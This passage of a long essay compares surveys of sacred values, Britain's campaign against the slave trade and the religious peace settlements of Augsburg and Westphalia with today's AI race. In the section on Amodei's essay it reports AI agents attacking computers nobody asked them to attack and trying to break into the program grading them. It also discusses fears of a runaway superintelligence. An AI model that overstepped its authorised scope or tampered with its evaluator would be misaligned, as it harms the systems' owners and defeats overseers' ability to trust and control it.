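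Part of the objection to repugnant markets may be about inequality. Hild and Schmidhäuser suggest, in an undated working paper, that opposition may weaken if the two parties are on a more equal economic footing. If so, the abundance argument works better here than one might expect. In a world without poverty, no one would need to sell a kidney to pay the rent, so people who object only to sellers' desperation would no longer have a reason to object. But people who think no one should ever sell a kidney would still object, and greater wealth would not satisfy them.

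### Offers that make people angrier

In the kidney survey, the benefit went to patients. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran, Douglas Medin and Khalil Shikaki studied what happens when the benefit goes to the objectors' own side. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 719 Palestinian refugees and 535 Palestinian students. Each respondent read about a hypothetical peace deal in which their side gave up something important. For settlers this was land, and for refugees it was the right to return to homes in what is now Israel.

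Some respondents read only about the basic deal, and others read about one that added a material benefit for their own people. A third group read about a deal in which the other side also gave up something sacred to it, at no material gain to the respondents. Ginges and colleagues looked separately at people who treated the issue as a *sacred value*, meaning they thought it wrong to give way however great the benefit. Nearly half of the settlers took this view of the land.

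Among these people, those offered the material benefit reported more anger at the deal, or more support for violence against it, than those who had read the basic version. The symbolic concession made them less hostile. An economist would expect the opposite, since the money made the deal strictly better for the respondents and the symbolic concession gave them nothing they could spend.

If Wardens are like this, the Makers can't simply buy their consent with the 10.5% of wealth that the earlier formula gives. An offer of money might persuade the Wardens that the Makers treat a moral question as a matter of price. The Makers might do better, possibly at very little cost, to give up something they themselves hold dear, or to say publicly that the Wardens' worry about careless treatment is justified.

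The deals were hypothetical, and the respondents reported feelings and opinions instead of acting on them. Some of their wants were also personal, since a settler may be defending his own house and a refugee may want to live in her grandfather's village. The study is evidence that people refuse money for things they hold sacred, but not that they are especially likely to do so when the want is about someone else's life.

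A flat refusal isn't always final, either. In *Protected Values* (1997), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied people who say that no benefit could justify certain acts, such as destroying a species. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Sarah Leshner found that such people often gave way when they had to think of counterexamples, or when the harm was small or unlikely enough. Some people who say "never" mean it, but others just haven't thought of a case in which they would say yes. The second group might accept a deal after patient negotiation, though a rival in a race may not have time for that.

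### Paying for places one will never see

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The state wanted to know how much the damage mattered to Americans who had no intention of going there. In early 1991 its researchers interviewed 1,043 people in their homes across the country. They described a programme of escort ships that would prevent another such spill over the following ten years, and asked each person whether they would vote for it if it cost their household a one-time tax. The first price each person heard was $10, $30, $60 or $120.

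About two thirds said they would vote for the programme at $10, and about a third at $120. Richard Carson and colleagues first estimated that the typical household would pay about $31, or $2.8 billion for the whole country. Their full results, published in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (2003), used averages instead, which gave a minimum total of almost $5 billion.

Nobody had to pay the tax, so these figures are probably less reliable than they look. But the researchers took care to remind respondents that the money would leave them less to spend on other things, and support fell as the tax rose, as it should if people were taking the question seriously. Millions of Americans apparently cared about a coast they would never visit. Hardly anybody wanted the opposite outcome, though, since tanker accidents aren't part of anyone's way of life and the programme didn't require anyone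 to give up something they valued beyond the tax.

Another study from the same period raised doubts about what such answers mean. William Desvousges and colleagues, in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (1993), stopped shoppers at malls in Atlanta and told them that migrating birds were dying in ponds of waste oil. The researchers asked how much each household would pay for nets to cover the ponds. Some shoppers were told that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000, and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

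This pattern is known as *scope insensitivity*. The birds in the first group were worth 4 cents each to an average household, and those in the last group about a twentieth of a cent. If each bird had mattered as much as the last, a household willing to pay $80 for the smallest group would have paid close to $8,000 for the largest. (Shoppers would feel a bill like that, but not enough to explain the difference. With logarithmic value and $50,000 to spend, the answer would still be about $7,400.)

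Exxon, which had an interest in showing that such surveys were unreliable, paid for this research. Carson and other critics also pointed out that the shoppers had learned what share of all the birds would die. That share was well under 1% in the first group, under 1% in the second and about 2% in the third, so someone who cared about the share would have found the three problems similar. Carson later collected many other surveys in which people paid more to save more, though the increase was usually much less than proportional.

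The critics' evidence weakens the claim that people ignore quantity altogether, but it gives little support to the view that ordinary moral wants are linear in resources. A person with a linear want should be willing to pay close to ten times as much for ten times the benefit, at least while the sums are small compared with their income. On average, respondents' willingness to pay rarely rises that much.

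### What flat answers say about dividing a universe

Suppose a Warden answers as the Atlanta shoppers did, and objects about equally to a thousand digital minds and to a million. Then growth that lets the Makers create more minds does not raise the share of her wealth she would pay to stop them. The earlier calculations set β, her dislike of the Makers' digital minds, at 0.1, which means she would pay 9.5% of her wealth, and she would still pay 9.5% after thousandfold growth. If her dislike were instead proportional to the number of minds, and thousandfold growth let the Makers create a thousand times as many, β would rise to 100 and she would give up practically everything she owned to stop them.

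This is bad news for dividing the space. If her dislike were proportional to the space the Makers occupy, confining them to a hundredth of it would remove 99% of her dislike. When her answers are flat, the effect of confining the Makers depends on why the answers are flat.

| Why her answers barely change | What she gains if the Makers accept a hundredth of the space |
|---|---|
| She pays for the feeling of having helped | Little, though a cheap gesture might satisfy her anyway |
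| Each further mind adds less to her concern than the last | Little, unless the number left is very small |
| She thinks the practice is wrong, however rare it is | Nothing, unless it stops altogether |
| She cares about the fraction of the universe affected | A great deal |
| She can't picture numbers that large | Unclear until she has thought about it |

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch argued for the first explanation in *Valuing Public Goods* (1992), suggesting that people in such surveys are buying moral satisfaction. The third explanation connects the bird survey to the kidney example. Baron and Spranca found that people with protected values tend to treat quantity as irrelevant, so destroying one species seems to them about as wrong as destroying several. Someone who gives the same answer however many birds are at stake may therefore hardly care or may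 be unwilling to make any trade. An average of $80 doesn't distinguish between the two, and rivals who wanted to make a deal would need to know which they were facing.

Averages also obscure the few people whose wants are linear. One total utilitarian's honest answer to such a survey would barely change the average of a thousand responses. This doesn't harm predictions of what the public would vote for, but it could badly mislead someone predicting the behavior of a small group with a very large share of the world's resources.

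### Whether concern keeps up with wealth

All these calculations assumed that β is the same for a rich Warden as for a poor one, so she always offered the same share of what she had. Surveys of environmental goods suggest that real people don't do this. Jette Bredahl Jacobsen and Nick Hanley pooled surveys from six continents in *Are There Income Effects on Global Willingness to Pay for Biodiversity Conservation?* (2009), and found that people in richer countries would pay more to conserve nature, but a smaller share of their incomes.

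Suppose the amount a Warden will pay is proportional to the square root of her wealth. If she offers $9,500 when she has $100,000, then a thousandfold increase in her wealth, to $100 million, raises her offer only about 32 times, to about $300,000. That is 0.3% of her wealth, instead of the 9.5% that a constant β implies. The payment the Makers would need to make for her consent falls as a share of wealth in the same way, so the abundance argument looks considerably stronger.

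This extrapolates a long way from the evidence. The richest countries in such surveys have perhaps a hundred times the income per head of the poorest, and respondents everywhere still had other things to spend their money on. People's ideas about what is wrong may also change as they get richer. Conservation surveys also measure how much people want more of something good. They are much weaker evidence about someone who wants to abolish a practice, because she may not weigh ending it against other things she could buy.

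### Digital minds and the far future

The Wardens' opinion is no longer unusual. In 2021 and 2023, the Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience survey asked representative samples of US adults about AI systems that might have feelings. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, from 3,500 responses. In 2023, 69% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, and 63% a ban on AI smarter than humans. Opposition had grown since 2021. One in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI.

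A respondent could favour a ban for several reasons. She might fear for her own safety or her job, which are personal preferences. She might think that the minds would suffer, or that creating them is wrong in itself, which are external ones. Support for legal rights suggests that some respondents were concerned for the minds themselves, but the headline figure doesn't separate the motives. The survey also doesn't specify how far the ban would reach. An American who supports a ban on sentient AI at home may not care what happens in another country, let alone in another galaxy. Agreeing with a ban in a questionnaire is also free, like deleting an offer in Cologne.

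A poll in autumn 2025 has the same difficulty. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI, and 64% said nobody should build it, either ever or until it is proven safe. Most of them presumably want to stay alive. If safety were their only concern, a convincing proof of safety would satisfy them, but Wardens would still object.

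The public's wishes for space itself are less clear. When the Pew Research Center asked more than 10,000 American adults in 2023 what NASA's top priorities should be, 60% included watching for asteroids that could hit the Earth. Only 12% included sending astronauts to the Moon, and 11% sending them to Mars. People who rank Mars that low may not have settled views about the use of distant galaxies. If so, people could easily agree on how to divide the cosmos, because few would mind the result. But they might also form views only once somebody proposes to do something there, as people did about surrogacy after doctors made it possible.

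### From students to governments and companies

In these studies, wishes about strangers' lives are common, a minority of people won't trade them for any benefit on offer, and the wishes rarely grow in proportion to the numbers involved. There are problems with treating a government or a company as a very large participant with the same tastes, though the size of the stakes may be the least of them. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth's 1999 review of dozens of experiments found that raising the payments usually left the average result unchanged. But the highest stakes in any laboratory amount to a few months' income, and no experimenter can risk a participant's life.

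How much people would pay is also a poor guide to what their government will do. In a large country a single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter can support an expensive ban on other people's conduct while adding almost nothing to what she can expect to pay. Her position is closer to that of the Cologne students, who restricted strangers for free, than to that of the Zurich bystanders, who spent their own points. Citizens who would each refuse to pay much for a cause may still elect a government that spends a great deal on it. Roth and Wang's results show that a government may also ignore what most of its citizens think. The Alaska survey suggests that a levy based on what people would willingly pay would raise almost $5 billion, which is a generous budget for escort ships but would not pay for a war against a major power.

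For a company racing to build powerful AI, the opinions that matter are those of a few founders, directors and investors, who aren't a random sample of the public. Someone who starts such a company out of conviction about how the future should go is more likely than an ordinary student to have strong preferences about the whole universe, and perhaps less likely to be among the 38% who leave other people's options alone. Someone who joined for the money may have no such preferences. Surveys of the public can't show which kind of person is in charge.

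The experiments also leave out retaliation. The Zurich bystanders knew that the player they punished couldn't punish them back, and the strangers in Cologne couldn't delete the students' own offers. A government that tries to stop another from creating digital minds has to expect retaliation, so it has to care more about getting its way than any of these participants needed to.

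## Historical cases: paying to change life abroad, and dividing territory by creed

Governments have accepted such risks before. After 1807 Britain spent sixty years trying to end the slave trade, which other countries wanted to continue. In 1555, by contrast, Catholic and Lutheran rulers in the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of mostly German states, agreed to leave each other's territories alone. These two hand-picked cases can show that preferences about how other people live can lead to costly policy, and that a division of territory can hold for a time, but not how often either happens.

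### Britain against the slave trade

Britain probably had more to lose from ending the Atlantic slave trade than any other country. Its ships carried 52% of the slaves taken across the ocean between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar. Parliament nevertheless banned Britons from the trade in 1807. Kaufmann and Pape (1999) recount in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* that abolitionists expected other countries to follow. Several agreed in principle, but slavers could escape the British navy by changing flags, and they still shipped about 525,000 people a decade between 1811 and 1850.

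Britain set out to stop foreigners from trading slaves. It negotiated treaties that let its navy search their ships, paid some governments and threatened others. Its patrol off West Africa grew from fewer than ten ships before 1835 to about thirty after 1844. Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent in 1839, and Brazilian ships in 1845. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships there. Brazil's government moved against the trade within weeks, and Cuba banned slave imports in 1867.

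Kaufmann and Pape estimate that all this cost about 5,000 British lives, mostly from disease. (Royal Museums Greenwich gives a figure of more than 1,500, but for naval personnel only.) They put the economic cost at 1.78% of national income a year for sixty years:

| Source of loss | Share of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
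| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to slavers | 0.55% |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost trade in carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices at home | 0.24% |

These items add up to 1.95%. The difference from 1.78% equals the figure for exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the item above it.

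Kaufmann and Pape chose this case because they know of no costlier moral effort by a modern state. By comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23% of national income between 1975 and 1996, and the United States left Somalia after losing eighteen soldiers. Britain's 1.78% is still only about a fifth of the 9.5% of her wealth that the imaginary Warden would give up. But that is only what Britons did pay, and they may have been willing to pay more.

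Most of the cost was income Britain gave up by changing its own conduct. The direct cost of making foreigners stop was 0.05%, about a fifth of the later aid figure. But that part of the campaign caused most of the deaths and led to a war scare with the United States in 1841. French anger over the searches forced Britain to suspend its search agreement with France in 1845. Kaufmann and Pape think this quarrel helped push Britain towards an alliance with Russia that it would have preferred to avoid.

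Britain also bought off opponents at home. In 1833 Parliament agreed to free more than 800,000 slaves in the colonies and pay their owners £20 million, about 5% of GDP according to *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Most abolitionists opposed the payment because they denied that anyone could own a person. The payment passed because most members of Parliament were wealthy men who didn't want to set a precedent against private property. The post defends it as the only practical and peaceful way to free the slaves. Parliament could buy out the owners because it could raise the money and enforce the law in the colonies, but it could not enforce a law in Brazil.

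Britain paid for this even though it still had other uses for its money. Its national debt was then about 225% of annual output, and voters were demanding lower taxes.

### How a minority got its way

Most Britons thought slavery immoral by the mid-eighteenth century, but hardly anybody organised against it until the 1780s. A historian interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* describes many people who learned about the slave trade, were horrified and did nothing.

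Kaufmann and Pape explain the change through religion and party politics. Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, formed the core of the movement. Many believed that God would punish the whole nation for tolerating slavery, and they saw the slave owners as part of the same corrupt establishment that kept them out of universities and public offices. John Wesley, who led the Methodists, wrote in 1774 that if the sugar islands could not be farmed without slaves, it would be better to leave the islands "uncultivated forever", so no amount of sugar could have satisfied his wish to end slavery there.

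After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21% of voters. Between 1835 and 1857 the two main parties were only 4 to 16 percentage points apart in national elections, so neither could safely offend them. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll", in which a party that doesn't much care about a moral cause adopts it to win or keep power. The Whig government fell in 1841 after it proposed to let in slave-grown sugar on equal terms.

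The logroll had limits, because cheap sugar was popular. In 1846 Parliament equalised the sugar duties, which raised the demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil. In 1850 a motion to withdraw the African patrols failed by 232 votes to 154. The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, whose study Marginal Revolution summarises, find that ideology was the main reason members voted to keep the patrols. But the vote isn't a clean test of ideology, because according to *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012), the motion would have won more support if the prime minister and foreign secretary hadn't threatened to resign.

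A few determined voters can therefore make a government's enmity towards a rival much stronger than the average citizen's.

The abolitionists had mixed motives. *The Moral Geography of British Anti-Slavery Responsibilities* (2012) emphasises complicity, Britons' sense of responsibility for what their own country did. Someone with only that motive could have stopped once Britain had freed its slaves. The movement instead turned to Cuba and Brazil, which suggests that many members also objected to slavery where no Briton was to blame. But some thought foreign slavery threatened Britons as well. Russell Lant Carpenter, a Unitarian, argued in 1851 that if the British didn't reform America, America would corrupt them.

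### Commerce, strategy and justice

Some historians and many foreigners have doubted that morality had much to do with Britain's campaign against the slave trade. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the sugar colonies were already in decline, so abolition suited British capitalism. Kaufmann and Pape regard this argument as discredited, since sugar production reached a record in 1805, just before the ban. French and American critics suspected that Britain searched ships as a cover for controlling the seas. But the West African naval bases were thousands of miles from the valuable trade routes and had almost no other use at the time.

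The best commercial explanation is that once Britain had given up slaves, it had a reason to deprive its competitors of them, but this applies only to the later campaign. Kaufmann and Pape reply that by the late 1830s, depriving competitors of slaves would mainly have raised the price of sugar and other tropical goods for British consumers. The planters would have gained, but they no longer had any influence.

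Strategy sometimes played a part. Until 1814 Britain was at war with most of the slave-trading nations and would have attacked their ships anyway. Later the campaign against the slave trade drew Britain into territory it hadn't sought. The navy installed a friendlier ruler in Lagos in 1851, and Britain annexed the city ten years later.

How much the campaign achieved is less certain. The West African patrols freed about 150,000 people between 1808 and 1860, whereas slavers shipped some 2.1 million between 1811 and 1850. Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade, mostly by coercing Brazil and Cuba. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* gives Brazil a larger role. Brazil had banned the trade in 1831 without effect, and its government was not strong enough to enforce a ban until the late 1840s. In 1850 its leaders feared ruined commerce, slave revolts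 and war with Britain at a time when they also expected war with Argentina. British force probably determined when the trade ended, but only Brazilians could keep it from resuming. *British Empire and the Suppression of the Slave Trade to Brazil* instead treats the end of the trade as part of changes in the world economy.

None of this makes the abolitionists' preference bad. It was external, but so was the slave owners' wish to decide how other people lived. An official who ignored all external preferences, as Dworkin and Chang recommend, should still have ended the trade, because the slaves' wishes about their own lives would have counted in full. In practice the slaves had no votes in Parliament and no navy, so they depended heavily on strangers who cared about them.

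Respect for borders helped the slave traders. In 1817 the British judge Sir William Scott ruled that Britain couldn't search foreign ships in peacetime without a treaty. He said no government had the right to free Africa by "trampling on the independence of other states in Europe". The Makers could quote him to defend their half of the galaxies, but if their digital minds are really prisoners, that defence is no better than Brazil's.

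The campaigners' cause was just, but they weren't respectful of the people they rescued. The navy registered many of them for compulsory apprenticeships in Sierra Leone instead of taking them home. Richards, in *The Adjudication of Slave Ship Captures, Coercive Intervention, and Value Exchange*, describes three men there who swore in 1844 that slavers had captured them a second time.

### The ruler's religion

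German Catholics and Lutherans had fought two wars in ten years when their leaders met at Augsburg in 1555. They couldn't agree about doctrine and expected many more wars, so, as RETOPEA's *Augsburg 1555* paraphrases the treaty, they postponed the question of religion. German History in Documents and Images' *The Religious Peace of Augsburg* gives the main terms in translation:

- Catholic and Lutheran rulers would not make war on each other over religion.
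- No ruler would try to convert another ruler's subjects, or protect them against their lord.
- Subjects who wanted to leave because of their faith could sell their property, pay what they owed and go, taking their families.
- Both faiths would continue in the self-governing cities that already had both.

Within these limits, each ruler could require subjects to accept the territory's official religion or emigrate. In 1586 the law professor Joachim Stephan summed this up as *cuius regio, eius religio*, which *Augsburg, Religious Peace of (1555)* translates as "whose the regime, his the religion".

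This kind of division should fail for people with universe-wide wants. A Catholic prince who thought Lutherans were leading souls to hell still had Lutherans across the border, and he had promised not to preach to them. The right to emigrate helped Catholics who lived under a Lutheran ruler, but it did nothing about the Lutherans who stayed. Even so, the Empire avoided another general religious war for 63 years, until 1618.

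The treaty left several disputes open. It protected only Catholics and Lutherans, and in the 1560s one of the seven princes who elected the emperor became a Calvinist. The two sides also disagreed about bishops who ruled territories of their own. King Ferdinand, who presided for his brother the emperor, decreed that a bishop who left the Catholic Church must give up his lands and office. The Archbishop of Cologne became a Protestant in 1582 and tried to keep his, which would have given Protestants a majority among the electors. It took a war of about five years to remove him.

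Lutheran rulers could keep the church property they had taken by 1552, but the treaty didn't protect later seizures. Gaining land and votes would help either side overturn the peace, so there was a commitment problem here too.

### Religion or power?

Historians disagree about how far religion caused the Thirty Years' War (1618–48). An older encyclopedia article, Christian Classics Ethereal Library's *Westphalia, Peace of*, gives the state of religion in Bohemia as the immediate cause. Protestant leaders there had obtained a guarantee of free worship from the emperor in 1609, and their revolt in 1618 began the war.

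Power explains more of what followed. Repgen's *Negotiating the Peace of Westphalia* lists four conflicts that the peace congress was supposed to end, including France's wars with Spain and with the emperor. All three powers were Catholic, and France was allied with Lutheran Sweden. In *Europe's Tragedy* (2009), Peter Wilson argues that the Thirty Years' War was not primarily religious and stresses quarrels over the Empire's constitution. Robert Bireley, who studied the Jesuit confessors at Catholic courts, gives religion more weight, especially around 1630.

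In 1629, when Emperor Ferdinand II was winning the Thirty Years' War, he ordered Protestants to return all the church land they had taken since 1552. The order served his faith and his power, so it fits both the religious and the political accounts of the war. Sweden invaded the following year. Religion seems to have started the war and made it harder to settle, while rivalry between states prolonged it.

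### Freezing the map in 1648

The Peace of Westphalia restored the Augsburg settlement, but extended it to Calvinists and made 1 January 1624 the benchmark date for church property. Protestants in Catholic territories could keep practising their religion if they had done so in 1624. According to the Library of Congress' *The Peace of Westphalia* (2017), people of the other faith could also worship at home and raise their children in their own religion. The Library describes the ruler's right to set the religion as surviving with these limits, whereas German History in Documents and Images states that the treaty cancelled the right to make subjects conform or leave.

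On either reading, the new settlement dealt with some of the external wants that the old one had ignored. A Protestant prince now had a guarantee about how a Catholic neighbour would treat Protestants. The fixed date also reduced what either side could gain by converting a ruler. When the Elector of Saxony became a Catholic in 1697 to win the Polish crown, Saxony stayed Lutheran. For the Wardens and the Makers, the equivalent would be a minimum standard for digital minds in both halves. That would satisfy a Warden who worries about cruelty, but not one who wants no digital minds.

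The settlement lasted until 1803. Schmidt, in *The Peace of Westphalia as fundamental law of the complementary Empire-State*, calls it a fiercely defended body of law. People might have kept to it because they no longer cared what their neighbours believed, or because they no longer thought they could change those beliefs.

The Catholics and Lutherans who made the Peace of Augsburg in 1555 clearly still cared about religion in each other's territories. The treaty was supposed to last only until the churches reunited, and it committed both sides to seeking reunion by peaceful means. Ferdinand II's order of 1629 suggests that restraint depended partly on the chances of success, since he tried to undo much of the division when he thought he could.

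Many people still cared about their neighbours' religion after 1648. In 1731 the Archbishop of Salzburg expelled about 20,000 Protestants and gave those without property about a week to leave. Protestant rulers objected, and Prussia took in most of the exiles, but nobody went to war over them. Indifference may have spread later, but the division of territory by creed had already held for decades among people who thought their neighbours were damned. But it held while neither side expected to win, and the first holder of a very powerful AI system might expect to.

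## What AI companies, governments and movements say they are competing for

The rulers who made peace at Augsburg knew what divided them. People who compete over AI today are harder to read, because they often give several reasons for wanting to be ahead, sometimes in the same paragraph. The reasons fall into four groups:

- they want the profits or the economic growth for themselves;
- they want to be safe from a rival who would otherwise have better weapons;
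- they think a rival would be careless and cause a disaster;
- they want the world at large to run in a certain way, for example under democratic governments.

Only the fourth is an external preference. Fear of a careless rival resembles one because it concerns what the rival does, but people with this fear would mostly stop objecting if the rival were too far away for an accident to reach them.

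### Four reasons in one essay

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) touches on all four. Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and wants to show that a company can "build carefully and succeed commercially". He fears carelessness at his own company as well as at others. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program grading them. Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly might take over the entire internet. He also worries that holding back would leave AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers", and he hopes that AI will bring "a renaissance of democracy and freedom".

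He proposes slowing down enough for safety work to keep up. Outside evaluators would work inside every leading company, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace, and governments would try to bring in China.

However, *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says American companies could slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. He expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to run risks that American companies are avoiding. Even if they avoided those risks too, he thinks a Chinese lead would let them "militarily dominate democracies".

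Amodei would probably still mind what the Chinese government did with AI at home even if the democracies had a perfect defence against Chinese weapons. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he recalls his dream that powerful AI would improve life "for everyone". He has also pointed out that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by their own government, which defending the democracies would not prevent.

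In 2024 Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A country that only wants to be safe can settle for a defence that works, so wanting 1991 to last forever seems to involve a view about how other countries should be governed. But Amodei may want superiority only because he doubts that any defence would work against AI weapons, and his words are consistent with that.

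Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Drones need factories, minerals and engineers as well as a good model, and a country may lead in some uses of AI and trail in others. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it will soon lose its chance to act, which is the situation in which Fearon expects a preventive war.

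### What governments say

Donald Trump has justified the AI race by saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that if China took the lead, "Nothing else would matter". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes both. Neither man explains in these remarks what the winner would do, so greed, fear or ideology could explain the remarks about equally well.

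The White House was more specific in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It describes a race for "global dominance", in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. Those benefits are forms of wealth and security. Setting standards could serve either, since a country earns more when others buy its technology, but it could also let the winner decide how machines treat people in other countries.

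China's official texts put more weight on each state's authority within its own borders. Its Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes drawing ideological lines between countries. Its generative AI rules from the same year require services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". Together these resemble the Peace of Augsburg, which let each ruler choose the religion of his own territory.

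A government that wanted influence abroad would also have reason to talk about sovereignty, and China is also active abroad. According to Asia Times (2026), it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" (quoted by the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Each side describes its own aims as defence or development and the other's as domination.

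In September 2026 the two governments nevertheless agreed to talk. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). It would cover both the risks and the benefits of the technology, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

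Bessent gave more detail in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported his plans for a direct channel through which the two countries could warn each other of serious incidents, and for exchanges on how to test advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that he also said neither country should have any illusions about their differences over AI.

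Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own. China's state news agency reported that Xi wanted AI to stay "under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both accounts.

The two governments want the same thing on these topics, since neither gains from a false alarm or a runaway system. None of the topics concerns how either country should use AI on its own citizens. If the rivalry came only from fear of accidents and of each other, a dialogue like this could in time remove most of it. But the dialogue does not address any objections either government has to how the other rules, much as the princes at Augsburg did not settle their disagreements over doctrine.

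Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, suppose that states care only about survival and that the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, would gain a decisive military advantage. Racing would then invite an attack from a frightened rival, and the winner might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat a great power. Even if the winner kept control, the system could give the people running it so much power at home that it ended the democracy it was meant to protect.

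States that understood this would prefer that nobody raced, and would race only if they expected others to. Katzke and Futerman call this a *trust dilemma* rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections could therefore be enough to stop the race. But they assume that states mainly want to survive, and say they don't argue for this assumption. Their conclusion wouldn't hold for a state that wanted to decide how others live.

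Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from ordinary AI work. The New Indian Express is more doubtful, because a data centre training a successor AI looks the same from the outside as one answering users' questions. Similarly, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. So even two governments with no external wants might fail to reassure each other that neither is building superintelligence.

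### Who should inherit the future?

The US and Chinese governments both say that humans should stay in charge. Some people who think about AI disagree, and this disagreement may be the clearest clash of external preferences in the field.

Differing preferences about the future have already divided two of the industry's best-known figures. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes an argument at a party between Larry Page, a founder of Google, and Elon Musk. Page thought digital life was the natural and desirable next step in evolution, and he accused Musk of being a "speciesist" for favouring humans. Musk has since said that this disagreement was one of his reasons for helping to found OpenAI. If so, an external preference helped start one of the main companies in today's race. But Musk has an interest in telling the story this way, because he later fell out with OpenAI and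 founded a rival, xAI.

**A recognisably human future.** People on Musk's side of that argument want the future to carry on human values in ways we would recognise. A galaxy of machine minds that reflected deeply on morality and harmed nobody might still seem empty to them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, described to *Wired* in 2025 a future in which people travel to the stars and colonise the galaxy. Hardly any of his competitors would object, but someone who wants lifeless planets left as they are would.

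**A worthy successor.** Dan Faggella, who writes and organises events about what should come after humanity, uses the term *worthy successor* for a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future in their place. This is close to what Baum and Owe call replacement, except that humans needn't die. Faggella's hope would fail as completely as Musk's if the first superintelligence felt nothing or cared about nothing worthwhile, so he has his own reason to fear a careless race.

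Some people want to stop everyone from building some kinds of AI, for very different reasons. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposes a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it, because nobody knows how much the machines might suffer.

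| What people want | What would satisfy them | Would a share of the universe be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Descendants who live recognisably human lives | A home that nobody can take from them | Yes |
| Humans in charge everywhere | No independent AI power in any galaxy | No |
| A worthy successor | A mind with real moral value that decides the future | Nearly, since a small human reserve would cost very little |
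| No superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Proof of safety, and consent | Beside the point, since their concern is danger |
| No sentient AI until science can rule out mass suffering | Knowledge of which machines can suffer | Only if they don't mind suffering elsewhere |
| No sentient AI ever | A permanent ban everywhere | No |

The views in the first and third rows seem to allow a good bargain, in which humans keep the Milky Way, or just the Earth, and successors get the rest. But Faggella's successor is supposed to be in charge, so the human reserve would exist only as long as the successor allowed it. People who want a home that nobody can take from them will therefore want to know who would enforce the border.

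Supporting a worldwide ban on superintelligence doesn't show which kind of want a person has, although it makes her look like one of the Wardens. If a superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, somebody who cares only about her own life needs the ban to cover every country. If she wouldn't mind a superintelligence sealed in a galaxy it could never leave, she wanted the ban for safety. Only people in the second and last rows, and some who follow Metzinger, would certainly object to the sealed one. The *Statement on Superintelligence* falls somewhere in between, because its second condition lets the public refuse even a system everybody agrees is safe.

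### Rivals who would rather slow down

Several leaders of AI companies have said they would favor stopping together, which one might not expect if opposed visions drove the race between the companies. At Davos in January 2026 an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed: "I would prefer that." As Fudenberg and Koh note, he added that an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

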